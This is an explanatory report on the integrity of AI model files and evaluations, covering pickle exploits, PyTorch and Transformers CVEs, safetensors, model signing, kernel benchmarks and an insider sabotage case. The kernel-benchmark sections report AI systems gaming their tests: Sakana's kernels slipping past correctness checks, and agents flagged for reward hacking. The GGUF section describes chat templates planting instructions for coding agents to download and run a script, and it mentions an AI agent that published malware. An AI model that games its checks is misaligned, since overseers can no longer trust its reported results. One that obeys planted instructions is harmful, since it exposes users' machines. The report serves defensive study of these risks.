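A model file can do harm in two ways. It can run code on the computer that opens it, and that code might steal passwords or install other software. Or it can open safely but contain the wrong weights, settings or chat template, so the model behaves differently from the one the user wanted. The faulty tokenizer files for Mistral and Llama 3 models did the second kind of harm by accident.

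A better file format can stop a file from running code, but it can't ensure that the weights are the right ones. Users need something to check them against, such as a hash or a signature from the publisher.

### Why pickle files can run code

PyTorch has long saved models with pickle, Python's standard serialization format. Pickle can store almost any Python object, including types that programmers define themselves. It stores each object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python carries out when somebody loads the file. The instructions can import and call functions, because some objects can't be rebuilt any other way. Whoever writes the file can therefore make the reader's computer run functions that have nothing to do with the model.

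Weights don't need this flexibility because they are arrays of numbers, called tensors, and a program only has to know each tensor's name, shape and number format to read them. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* notes that many people in machine learning were unaware of the danger of pickle, although security specialists knew about it and PyTorch's documentation acknowledged it. Anyone can upload a model to the Hub, Hugging Face's public site, and the company could do no more about pickle files than flag suspicious ones.

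PyTorch's developers added a weights_only option, which opens pickle files with a restricted loader. This loader imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list, which covers what ordinary weights need, according to mikaylagawarecki's post *BC-Breaking Change* on PyTorch's developer forum. The post cites a ByteDance intern's attack on training jobs as a recent example of what an unrestricted loader allows. Users who store other objects in their files must approve them one by one or turn the option off.

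PyTorch turned the option on by default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025. PyTorch (2025) called this an important security improvement, but the change broke some existing programs. People who had saved a whole model object, rather than just its weights, could no longer load it without turning the option off.

### CVE-2025-32434

Eleven weeks later, on April 18, 2025, PyTorch users learned that the researcher Ji'an Zhou had found a way for a malicious file to run code even with weights_only turned on. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) lists version 2.5.1 and all earlier versions as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix. According to Zhou's advisory, PyTorch's own security page had described loading with this option as safe.

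*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 on the current version of the standard scale and 9.8 on the previous one. Users who had moved to version 2.6 were already protected when the flaw was announced, but everyone else had spent those eleven weeks with a safeguard that did not work, and some may have opened files from strangers because they trusted it.

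vLLM, the inference engine in which AI21 found the integer overflow, had relied on the same option. Its developers had turned on weights_only to try to fix an earlier flaw that let a malicious model run code on the server. Zhou and Li'shuo Song reported that the fix did nothing because a standard installation of vLLM included PyTorch 2.5.1. The developers had to update PyTorch as well. OSV gives vLLM's version of the problem a severity of 9.8.

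In January 2026, Zhou found another flaw in the restricted loader. The loader did not check parts of the file carefully enough, so a malicious file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates this flaw at 8.8 and lists version 2.10.0 as the fix.

The option is still worth using because it blocks the ordinary way of running code from a pickle file. The forum post said only that the new default would "incrementally improve" safety, and that was more accurate than calling the option safe. The mistake was to rely on the option alone. A team that also opened unfamiliar models on a machine with no passwords and no outside connection would have had much less at risk when the option failed. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* recommends this kind of isolation whatever safety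 options are on.

### Safetensors

Hugging Face created safetensors so that people could share weights without pickle. Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file has no place for instructions or function calls. It begins with the length of its header. The header, written in a common text format called JSON, lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. To load a tensor, a program looks it up in the header and copies its numbers into memory.

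This also makes loading about 100 times faster on a CPU, according to EleutherAI's post, and lets a program read only the tensors it needs. Both gave people a reason to switch even if they weren't worried about security.

Even a simple file format can be unsafe if the program that reads it mishandles malformed files. *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of the safetensors library that two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits carried out from March 20 to 24, 2023. They read the core library, written in Rust, and the code that connects it to Python, looking mainly for missing input checks and unsafe memory use. They also ran automatic code analysis, reviewed the existing tests and wrote new ones that saved randomly generated tensors, loaded them again and compared the results.

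They reported ten problems. None was of high severity.

| Problem | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
|---|---|---|
| A file could contain extra data that belonged to no tensor | Medium | Library now rejects such files |
| Calculations of a tensor's size could overflow | Medium | Added a check |
| Too few tests used malicious inputs | Medium | Added tests and checks |
| Requests for part of a tensor ignored its shape | Low | Added a check |
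| Loose rules for the header could lead programs to read a file differently | Low | Improved the documentation |
| The project did not fix the versions of its Python dependencies | Low | Fixed the versions |
| Saving could crash on malformed JSON | Informational | Removed the cause |
| The library accepted empty tensors | Informational | Kept this for compatibility |
| The library accepted infinite and undefined numbers | Informational | Documented this |
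| The tool for converting PyTorch files could run malicious code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation step |

The extra data mattered most because it allowed a file to be valid in two formats at once. The consultants made safetensors files that were also valid PDF documents, ZIP archives or Keras models. Two programs could then read the same file as two different models, so a team might test one model and deploy the other. For this reason, the format's documentation on docs.rs now requires every byte of the data to belong to a tensor.

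Trail of Bits reviewed the repairs on April 26 and counted nine of the ten problems as resolved. The unresolved one was empty tensors, which PyTorch and other libraries sometimes produce. But some of the other nine partly remained. The conversion tool still has to open old PyTorch files, and the library still accepts undefined numbers (NaNs), so a file with ruined weights can still be valid.

EleutherAI announced that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to code execution, and that safetensors was ready to become the default format. The consultants were less enthusiastic, rating the library's memory safety as strong but its arithmetic, data handling and documentation as weak. They also advised Hugging Face to replace JSON in the next version of the format. Both accounts fit the findings, since the weaknesses were real but much less serious than pickle's.

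The audit was also small. Two people spent one week on one library and warned that their list of problems should not be considered complete. The audit did not cover other programs that read safetensors files with their own code.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, hired the auditors, and Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023) lists it as the client. According to the joint announcement, Hugging Face ordered the audit with EleutherAI and Stability AI, a company that makes image generators. The announcement does not say how they split the cost. No later independent audit of the library appears to be public.

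Hugging Face handed safetensors over to the PyTorch Foundation in 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project*. This places the format outside any single company, which seems more important now that NVIDIA has bought Hugging Face, a purchase Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

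### The 2026 flaw in Transformers

Safetensors protects only the weights. A model on the Hub usually comes with other files, including a configuration file that describes its structure, a tokenizer and sometimes Python code. Transformers runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting, which many organizations forbid their staff to do.

In February 2026, Pluto Security found that a malicious configuration file could bypass this setting. The library did not properly filter the file's values, so loading a model normally could run an attacker's code without warning. Storing all the model's weights in safetensors format did not prevent this. The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected only computers that had the optional kernels package installed. Hugging Face fixed it by blocking the dangerous values and requiring the user's consent before Transformers loads kernels from outside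 its official collection.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 29, 2025 | Transformers 4.56.0 introduces the flaw |
| February 23, 2026 | Pluto reports it |
| March 4, 2026 | Transformers 5.3.0 fixes it |
| May 24, 2026 | The CVE entry appears |
| June 4, 2026 | Pluto announces the flaw to the press |

The repair was quick, even though an automatic system had wrongly closed Pluto's first report as a duplicate. The public notice came 81 days later. Until then, the release notes listed a security vulnerability among routine repairs and did not indicate how serious it was. Companies often delay a notice so that users can upgrade before attackers learn of a flaw. In this case, the title of the public code change already described it as a security fix, and the delay gave users little reason to hurry. Nearly three months after the repair, people were still downloading the vulnerable versions 7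 to 8 million times a week.

SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) gives Pluto's estimate that the vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in the six months before the fix. This figure greatly overstates how many computers were at risk, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and Pluto counted only 1.7 million downloads of the kernels package in the same period. Pluto replies that the package is most common on GPU servers, which tend to hold the most valuable data. That may be true, but it doesn't make 232 million a good measure of exposure.

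The severity and the range of affected versions are also in dispute. Pluto proposed a severity score of 9.6, and Hugging Face reduced it to 7.8, the figure that OSV lists. OSV's description covers every version before 5.3.0, while Pluto traced the flaw to a change in 4.56.0 and considers older versions unaffected. Pluto's account of the affected versions is more convincing because it identifies the change that introduced the flaw.

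Pluto compares the case to CVE-2025-32434 because both flaws broke a setting that users had learned to regard as the safe one. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three more such flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators, that let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it. A milder flaw followed in September. *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (CERT/CC, 2026) describes how some versions of Transformers saved a model author's code to the user's computer before asking for consent, though they did not run it.

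Researchers found and reported these flaws, but attackers have succeeded with cruder methods. Shortly before Pluto's announcement, a fake model reached the top of the Hub's list of trending models and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. It stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, but only from people who ran a script that came with it. In November, an AI agent published models that stole credentials when loaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent was the first victim, because it had tested a model on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of any other victims.

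### Five malicious GGUF models

Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp. A GGUF file holds the weights, tokenizer and settings together. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that the file can also contain a chat template and system instructions. Few users look at these, though they shape what the model reads in every conversation.

On November 26, 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that they had been downloaded 2,428 times. Two accounts had published the models and advertised them as "uncensored" or as tools for hacking. Two of the files, with 1,946 downloads between them, had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, and the attackers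 used the chat templates to make these models print a command that would start it. In the other three, they used the chat templates to insert an instruction telling AI coding agents to download and run a script.

Loading the files did not start the attack, which worked only if the user ran the command or had given an agent permission to run commands. The "2400+ Victims" in the title are downloads. The number of infected computers is unknown and may be much smaller, since one person can download a file several times. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the first account uploaded its two models with harmless templates and replaced the templates only on November 26, so earlier downloads contained the trojan but not the text that would start it.

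A model's author can replace its files on the Hub without changing its name, so a team that reviews a model on Monday and downloads it again on Friday may get a different file. This is a good reason to record exactly which version the team reviewed. If the record includes the file's hash, the team can compare it with the hash of the new download and detect a difference immediately.

By November 29, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that a copy was still available that day from Ollama, another service that distributes models, where the page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick could identify the model without downloading it because the hash Ollama published for the file matched the one in Düzgün's analysis.

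*Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so the five malicious models amount to about one in 45,000. But Düzgün scanned 572,184 chat templates and looked for data hidden in the files without testing how the models behaved, so the scan does not show how many have altered weights.

Altered weights are much harder to recognize than a suspicious command in a template, which is readable text. A changed weight is one valid number among billions. Many GGUF files are also compressed versions of someone else's model, and compression changes almost every weight, so their hashes can't match the original's. A user can confirm that such a file is the one published by whoever compressed it, but has to trust that person to have started from the right model and changed nothing else.

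### Hashes and signatures

A published hash helps only if the user gets it from a trustworthy source. If the hash is on the same page as the file, an attacker who takes over the page can replace both. A digital signature removes this weakness because the publisher signs the hash with a key that no one else holds.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

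1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file that belongs to the model and writes the hashes in a list.
2. The software signs the list with the publisher's private key and saves the signature in a separate file.
3. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.
4. It then uses the publisher's public key to check the signature on the list.

If somebody changes a single weight, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list of hashes. If they change the list too, the signature check fails. The list can also cover the configuration, tokenizer and datasets. This is useful because the Transformers flaw involved a configuration file, so checking only the weights would have missed it.

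The standard also works with Sigstore, a free signing service, so that publishers don't have to keep a private key safe for years. The publisher logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. The user then checks that the right account signed the model.

Adoption has begun but is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. Google tried automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated the standard, but also describes the work there as an experiment and a prototype. Guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), another industry group, sets out maturity levels for organizations to work through as they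 start signing.

A valid signature shows who published a model and that the files have not changed since they were signed. Maruseac and colleagues go further when they write that a successful check confirms the model as "untampered and authentic", because the check can't rule out tampering before the signing. The account that uploaded the GGUF trojans could have signed its own files, and the signatures would have been valid. Signatures would still have helped anyone who accepts models only from publishers they know, and they would expose a stranger who claimed to be Meta.

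Signing also depends on the security of the publisher's account, because anyone who takes it over may be able to sign files in the publisher's name. Attackers have already hijacked a release of the Python package LiteLLM.

In the Kaggle trial, the site signed each model during upload, so the signature could not reveal changes made between training and upload. When OpenSSF launched the first full version of its signing software, it acknowledged that nothing on Kaggle or Hugging Face shows whether an uploaded model is the one its developers intended to produce. Maruseac advises signing a model as soon as training ends and checking the signature at every use.

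Signing a model at the end of training would protect its weights from then on, but it would not reveal errors already in them. If the BLOOM developers had signed their model before anyone noticed the DeepSpeed bug, every later signature check would have succeeded.

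## Evaluation code: benchmark results that were not real

A signature can show that a model's files are intact, but a benchmark score also depends on the evaluation harness that computed it. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written GPU kernels many times faster than PyTorch's. The company apologized within days because its harness had accepted some kernels without properly checking their answers.

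### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to rewrite PyTorch operations as kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform for GPUs. Sakana tested it on KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 tasks ranging from single operations to whole neural networks. For each task, the evaluation code runs the new kernel and the original PyTorch code on the same random inputs. If the outputs agree within a tolerance, the kernel's score is its speedup, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

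*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a search in which several language models proposed four kernels at a time, and the harness tested and timed them. Up to five of the kernels that had passed then went back to the models as examples, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models proposed four more.

Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Typical results in Sakana's paper were much smaller. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 1.34 times on all 250. The paper gives only a few examples of speedups of 50 times or more. These deserve the most suspicion, because a kernel that skips part of its work can easily be faster than one that does all of it.

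The Twitter user @main_horse ran some of the published kernels and found one that was slower than the PyTorch code it was supposed to beat. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let a kernel avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues credit @main_horse with helping to identify the problem and write that it affected "a small percentage of cases". Sakana's statement, which Halfacree quotes, refers to "a number of cases" and adds that the system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Neither source gives an exact number. Sakana made the evaluation code stricter and promised to revise the paper.

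Nobody had told Sakana's system to cheat, but it searched for kernels with high scores, and a kernel that avoided the check could get a very high one. The search could then give that kernel back to the language models as an example to build on. Sakana had some warning of this before the announcement, when it discarded some early results because the system had cheated in another way.

### The revised results

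In September 2025, Sakana's researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which reported a new run on the 200 simpler KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with loopholes. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x. The new run used newer language models, so 1.49x is not a correction of the February figures.

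The researchers also built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states. Unlike KernelBench, it also covers the backward pass of a training step. Forward kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and the gains for backward kernels were smaller. Some kernels lost speed at input sizes the system had not optimized them for, so even a real speedup may not help in another program.

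The web page that carried Sakana's original announcement now shows the abstract of *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, which mentions loopholes in existing benchmarks but not the company's earlier results.

However, the February kernels are still in circulation. Sakana published about 30,600 of them, labeled 17,481 as correct, and suggested using them to train other models. Any wrong labels could therefore affect those models.

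In March 2026, researchers at NVIDIA used a language model to review the kernels for 59 of the tasks (*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, 2026). For each task, the model read the fastest supposedly correct kernel and, if it rejected that one, moved on to the next fastest. They found an acceptable kernel for 52 tasks, with an average speedup of 1.13. The researchers used Sakana's reported times and did not run the kernels, so the review is evidence about whether the code does the intended work, but it can't confirm the speedups.

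### Hardware limits and repaired tasks

KernelBench's developers, a group at Stanford University, responded to this and other problems with a new version. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends comparing every reported time with the limits of the hardware. A GPU can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so

minimum time = max(operations / peak calculation speed, bytes / peak memory speed)

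Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about 2N³ operations, or about 137 billion when N is 4,096. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second in bfloat16, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading the two matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The GPU can do both at once, so the minimum total time is the larger figure, 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, it has skipped some of the work or the measurement is wrong.

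This check is useful because nobody has to know in advance what went wrong. But a time above the minimum doesn't show that the answer is right. The minimum also depends on the number format, so a kernel that uses less precise numbers than the task assumes can legitimately be faster.

The developers also repaired many of the tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 of them from its own tests. In some, the output barely changed with the input. In others, the output was so close to zero that almost any result would fall within the tolerance. The developers kept some of these tasks because they resembled real uses, and replaced a task only if they could not fix it.

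They also made many small tasks larger. One operation had taken 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel could hide the difference between a fast kernel and a slow one. In the new version, the operation takes about 7 milliseconds.

KernelBench v0.1 can draw its random inputs from a wider range of distributions, but still uses the original kind by default. The developers warn that new loopholes appear after they fix the known ones and still advise people to inspect any kernel with a very high score.

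### SOL-ExecBench and KernelGuard

NVIDIA built the hardware limit into the score of its own benchmark. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 problems from 124 AI models and estimated the minimum running time for each. SOL stands for "speed of light", an engineers' term for this limit. If T is the kernel's time, B the time of an already optimized baseline and L the limit, the score is

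score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. For example, if the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores about 0.67. A kernel that takes 40 would be faster than the limit, so the benchmark's operators would review both the kernel and their estimate of the limit.

The harness has several other kinds of integrity check:

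- It runs each submission in a separate process, so that one can't affect the next.
- It tests correctness several times on different random inputs, and supplies fresh inputs for every timed run.
- It confirms that the submission has not altered the functions that measure time.
- A language model reads the source code before the harness runs it.
- People review any kernel that might become a new baseline.

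NVIDIA ran its own optimizing agents on the whole benchmark, and its checks flagged 14.5% of their submissions for reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). The developers also removed problems whose descriptions allowed shortcuts. The 14.5% rate comes from one set of agents under pressure to find fast code, so it is weak evidence about kernels in ordinary software.

SOL-ExecBench's strict rules forbid a legitimate way of running several GPU operations at once, because it can make timings unreliable. Some valid kernels therefore can't reach their best speed. Lin and colleagues accept this because they expect large language-model kernels to gain little from the method.

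KernelGuard protects a live competition in which strangers and their coding agents submit kernels and can read the evaluation code. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes the system, which combines fixed rules written by experts, a check against physical limits, and a language model that looks for cheating. Findings that the language model reports with high confidence become new fixed rules, which take less computation to apply and are easier for people to inspect.

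In three competitions for AMD chips, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after the organizers added KernelGuard. This is encouraging, but both periods fall within the same 32 days, and some participants may have left or changed their approach for other reasons. Neither figure includes cheating that nobody recognized.

### What happens without the checks

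*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports how much cheating would have changed its results. The researchers had agents based on three OpenAI models write kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks, then reviewed every attempt for cheating. In one setup with GPT-5.2, the average speedup was 2.85 times after the review, but they would have reported 5.34 times without it.

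Once an agent had found a shortcut, its later attempts tended to keep it. Any search that builds on its own best results, including Sakana's, carries this risk, so a single harness error can affect every later attempt.

The researchers also repeated the GPT-5-mini experiments with explicit instructions not to cheat. The number of attempts flagged for cheating fell in two of the four setups and rose in the other two, in one case from 50 to 95. They ran each setup only once with each set of instructions, so the increases may be due to chance, but the checks were clearly still needed with the instructions in place.

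Their checks included a limit on plausible speed, but this flagged relatively few attempts. A language model did most of the checking by comparing each kernel with a description of the calculation it was supposed to do. That model can also make mistakes, so the corrected figure of 2.85 depends partly on its accuracy.

### Ordinary mistakes that pass a test

A kernel can also get a false score because of an accidental bug. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, argues that the usual tests of AI-written kernels are too narrow. These tests typically use a few random inputs, all of one size and number format, with a fixed tolerance.

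Sarkar put together 24 small kernels, 15 correct and nine with deliberate bugs modeled on known mistakes by language models. One left out a factor of one half, for example, and two left out a square root. A fuzzer tested each kernel on inputs of many sizes, including sizes that don't divide evenly into the blocks a GPU processes. It compared the results with those of the same calculation done on a CPU in 64-bit arithmetic, which has much smaller rounding errors than the kernels' 16-bit and 32-bit formats.

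This method caught all nine bugs and passed all 15 correct kernels. According to Sarkar, a conventional test had passed all 24. Catching some bugs depended heavily on which sizes were tested. One faulty kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen sizes but none of the 10 tests that used only regular sizes.

Sarkar then added another correct kernel and another faulty one, and repeated the experiment on five types of NVIDIA GPU, from a consumer card to the H100. The verdicts were the same on all five. This is good evidence that the tolerances were loose enough to avoid false alarms from differences between chips. It is less surprising that the bugs appeared on every GPU, since they were in the calculation and not the hardware.

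Sarkar wrote the bugs, so the experiment can't show how often language models make them. There is also reason to doubt that conventional tests would miss them. *KERNELMUTATE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted 11 testing methods to Sarkar's kernels, and every method caught all ten bugs. One of the methods was a plain test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, and it raised no false alarms.

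The two conventional tests differed, and Sarkar's may have used a different size or a looser tolerance. But leaving out the factor of one half doubles the kernel's output, which a reasonable comparison should usually detect. The experiment is therefore better evidence for testing with varied sizes than for the claim that ordinary tests miss these particular bugs.

### Tests of 838 published kernels

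KernelMutate gives better evidence about real AI-written code. It collected 838 kernels from three public sources, including one for each of 227 tasks in Sakana's archive. Most of the others came from sample results published for KernelBench. KernelMutate first tested each kernel on five random inputs in 32-bit arithmetic, then tried a wider range of tests.

| Source | Kernels | Failed the five-input test | No clear result | Passed | Passed but failed another 32-bit test |
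|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 85 | 17 | 14 | 54 | 9 |
| AI CUDA Engineer | 227 | 95 | 61 | 71 | 24 |
| KernelBench samples | 526 | 65 | 38 | 423 | 103 |
| Total | 838 | 177 | 113 | 548 | 136 |

About a quarter of the kernels that passed the first test failed a later one in the same number format. Another 362 failed only when the researchers switched to 16-bit numbers. Nearly all of these failed because they would not run, and their publishers may never have promised 16-bit support, so counting them as wrong would be misleading.

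Some of the 136 are also debatable. One kernel added a tiny constant before a division, so it gave a different result from PyTorch for extremely small inputs. A programmer might prefer that version. Another kernel overwrote the negative numbers in its input, while the PyTorch code left its input unchanged. That could corrupt a later calculation, but a test with only positive inputs would not detect the overwriting.

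Sakana's kernels did much worse than the KernelBench samples on the first test, although the archive had labeled all 227 as correct. The flaw in Sakana's harness may be one reason, but the researchers also used different software and a tight tolerance of 0.0001, and some kernels in the study failed before producing an answer. When the researchers loosened the tolerance to 0.01, failures in the Sakana and KernelBench collections fell from 160 to 109, so a good part of the apparent error rate depends on the tolerance chosen.

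The choice of inputs mattered much more than their number. Five random inputs exposed errors in 177 kernels, and 32 random inputs exposed errors in 179. When the 32 inputs included zeros, very large numbers and other unusual values, they exposed errors in 309.

But unusual inputs also cause more false alarms. The researchers' fullest set of tests flagged seven of Sarkar's 16 correct kernels, mostly on numbers close to the largest the format can hold. The researchers could not tell whether these were real faults, because they had not saved enough of the output.

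They also made 1,646 small changes to working kernels to see which ones a simple five-input test would catch. They showed that 616 of these changes altered a kernel's behavior. The test caught 539 of the 616 and missed 77, or 12.5%. Another 450 changes remained unresolved because no test had revealed a difference, though one might still exist. The true share of missed faults could therefore be higher, and it would be different for mistakes that language models make on their own.

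In another case, a published program contained a custom kernel but never called it. The program passed because it used PyTorch's own operations instead, and these gave correct answers. When the researchers ran the kernel itself, its output had the wrong shape.

### How large an error can pass as noise

A false speedup of 50x is far larger than any normal variation in timing, so anyone who reruns the kernel can recognize it. Smaller errors are harder to recognize. In NVIDIA's experiments, GPT-5-mini reached an average speedup of 1.56x in one run and 1.22x in another with a slightly different prompt. If cheating had added 0.2 or 0.3 to one of these results, the difference between the runs would not have looked unusual.

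Accuracy scores have the same problem. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so a harness that marks one correct answer wrong lowers the score by 3.3 points, well within the standard deviation of about 9 points that Yuan and colleagues measured.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how large an error would have to be to stand out. Suppose a team tests two versions of a model k times each, and the scores of each version have a standard deviation of σ. If the runs are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/k). A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard deviation:

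smallest clear difference ≈ 2σ√(2/k)

| Standard deviation | Runs of each version | Smallest clear difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 points (AIME'24) | 1 | 25 points |
| 9 points | 16 | 6 points |
| 9 points | 72 | 3 points |
| 1 point (MATH500) | 1 | 3 points |

With one run of each version, even a false gain of 20 points on AIME'24 could pass as noise, while a false gain of 3 points would be suspicious on MATH500, which has 500 problems. Noise is one reason a company can run evaluations and still miss a real fault, as Anthropic did with the compiler bug.

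These figures are close to a worst case, because Yuan and colleagues varied the hardware on purpose and the 9 points came from one model in bfloat16. A team that always uses the same GPUs and batch size should get much steadier scores. Repeating the test helps only if one of the two versions is correct. If both go through the same faulty harness, their scores may be wrong by the same amount, and more runs will not reveal the error.

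### Reproducible inference

The simplest way to reduce the noise itself is to use 32-bit arithmetic throughout, but storing a model's weights in 32 bits takes twice as much memory as in 16. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation.

Thinking Machines dealt instead with the order in which numbers are added, which can change with batch size. A server groups requests from different users into batches, so the answer to one user's question can depend on how many other people are using the server. The company asked a large Qwen model the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers.

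Its engineers then rewrote the kernels for matrix multiplication, normalization and attention so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in one speed test the time to answer 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42.

The developers of vLLM and of SGLang, another inference engine, have since added optional modes based on the same idea. Unlike Gensyn's rewritten operations, these modes don't guarantee the same answers on different types of GPU.

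Reproducible answers make changes much easier to notice. If a software update alters even one token, a team can see it without waiting for a benchmark score to fall. The team still has to find out whether the change is harmful, because a correct new kernel may round differently.

A reproducible score can also be misleading. If a model would solve half of all similar problems, its score on a 30-problem test has a standard error of about 9 percentage points from the choice of problems alone. Rerunning the test with identical arithmetic gives the same score and does not reduce that error.

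Reproducible answers help expose faults in the harness mainly because they let outsiders repeat the work. If another team can generate exactly the same answers, it can score them with its own code. Any difference between the two scores must then come from the scoring, and the teams can find the cause by comparing their marks question by question.

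## Deliberate interference: an insider at ByteDance and a hijacked software release

In the summer of 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, concluded that one of its interns had been sabotaging a research team's training jobs. It dismissed the intern in August and sued him in November.

### ByteDance's case against the intern

ByteDance described the case to its staff in an internal notice on November 5, 2024. *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarizes the notice. According to the notice, the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated its resources. In June and July, he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs, which wasted computing resources. ByteDance informed his university and two industry anti-fraud groups.

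At first, the company left any further punishment to the university. A ByteDance insider told the news site that the company went to court because the intern kept denying the attack, blamed other interns and complained to the police about rumors. A court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the case on November 25. TechNode reports that ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Legal experts thought the 8 million yuan was in line with the company's direct losses, including wasted computing power.

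ByteDance also said that online claims that the attack involved more than 8,000 GPUs and cost over $10 million were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The company maintained that the interference had affected one team's research and not its official projects or online services.

The court ordered the intern to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the company's 8 million yuan claim and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that he also had to give up all his wages. He has said that the 500,000 yuan equaled three years' wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether he lost the wages on top of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

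### Three accounts of the interference

Shortly after ByteDance sued the intern, Keyu Tian, a paper on which he was first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that his new company had raised nearly $30 million. On October 12 he gave his version of events on a podcast. Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long statement that contradicted him.

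| | ByteDance | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Action | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Stopped or froze another intern's program about five times | Altered code on the training cluster, including PyTorch's |
| Affected | One team's research | One intern's experiments | Two projects and some infrastructure staff |

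Tian admits that he interfered and that it was wrong. 杨 (2026), in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”*, quotes his explanation that the other intern had been stopping people's programs and that the team's leaders did nothing about it. He rejects the word "poisoning", which the Chinese press often uses for the case, and says he acted by hand on a few occasions, not continuously for two months.

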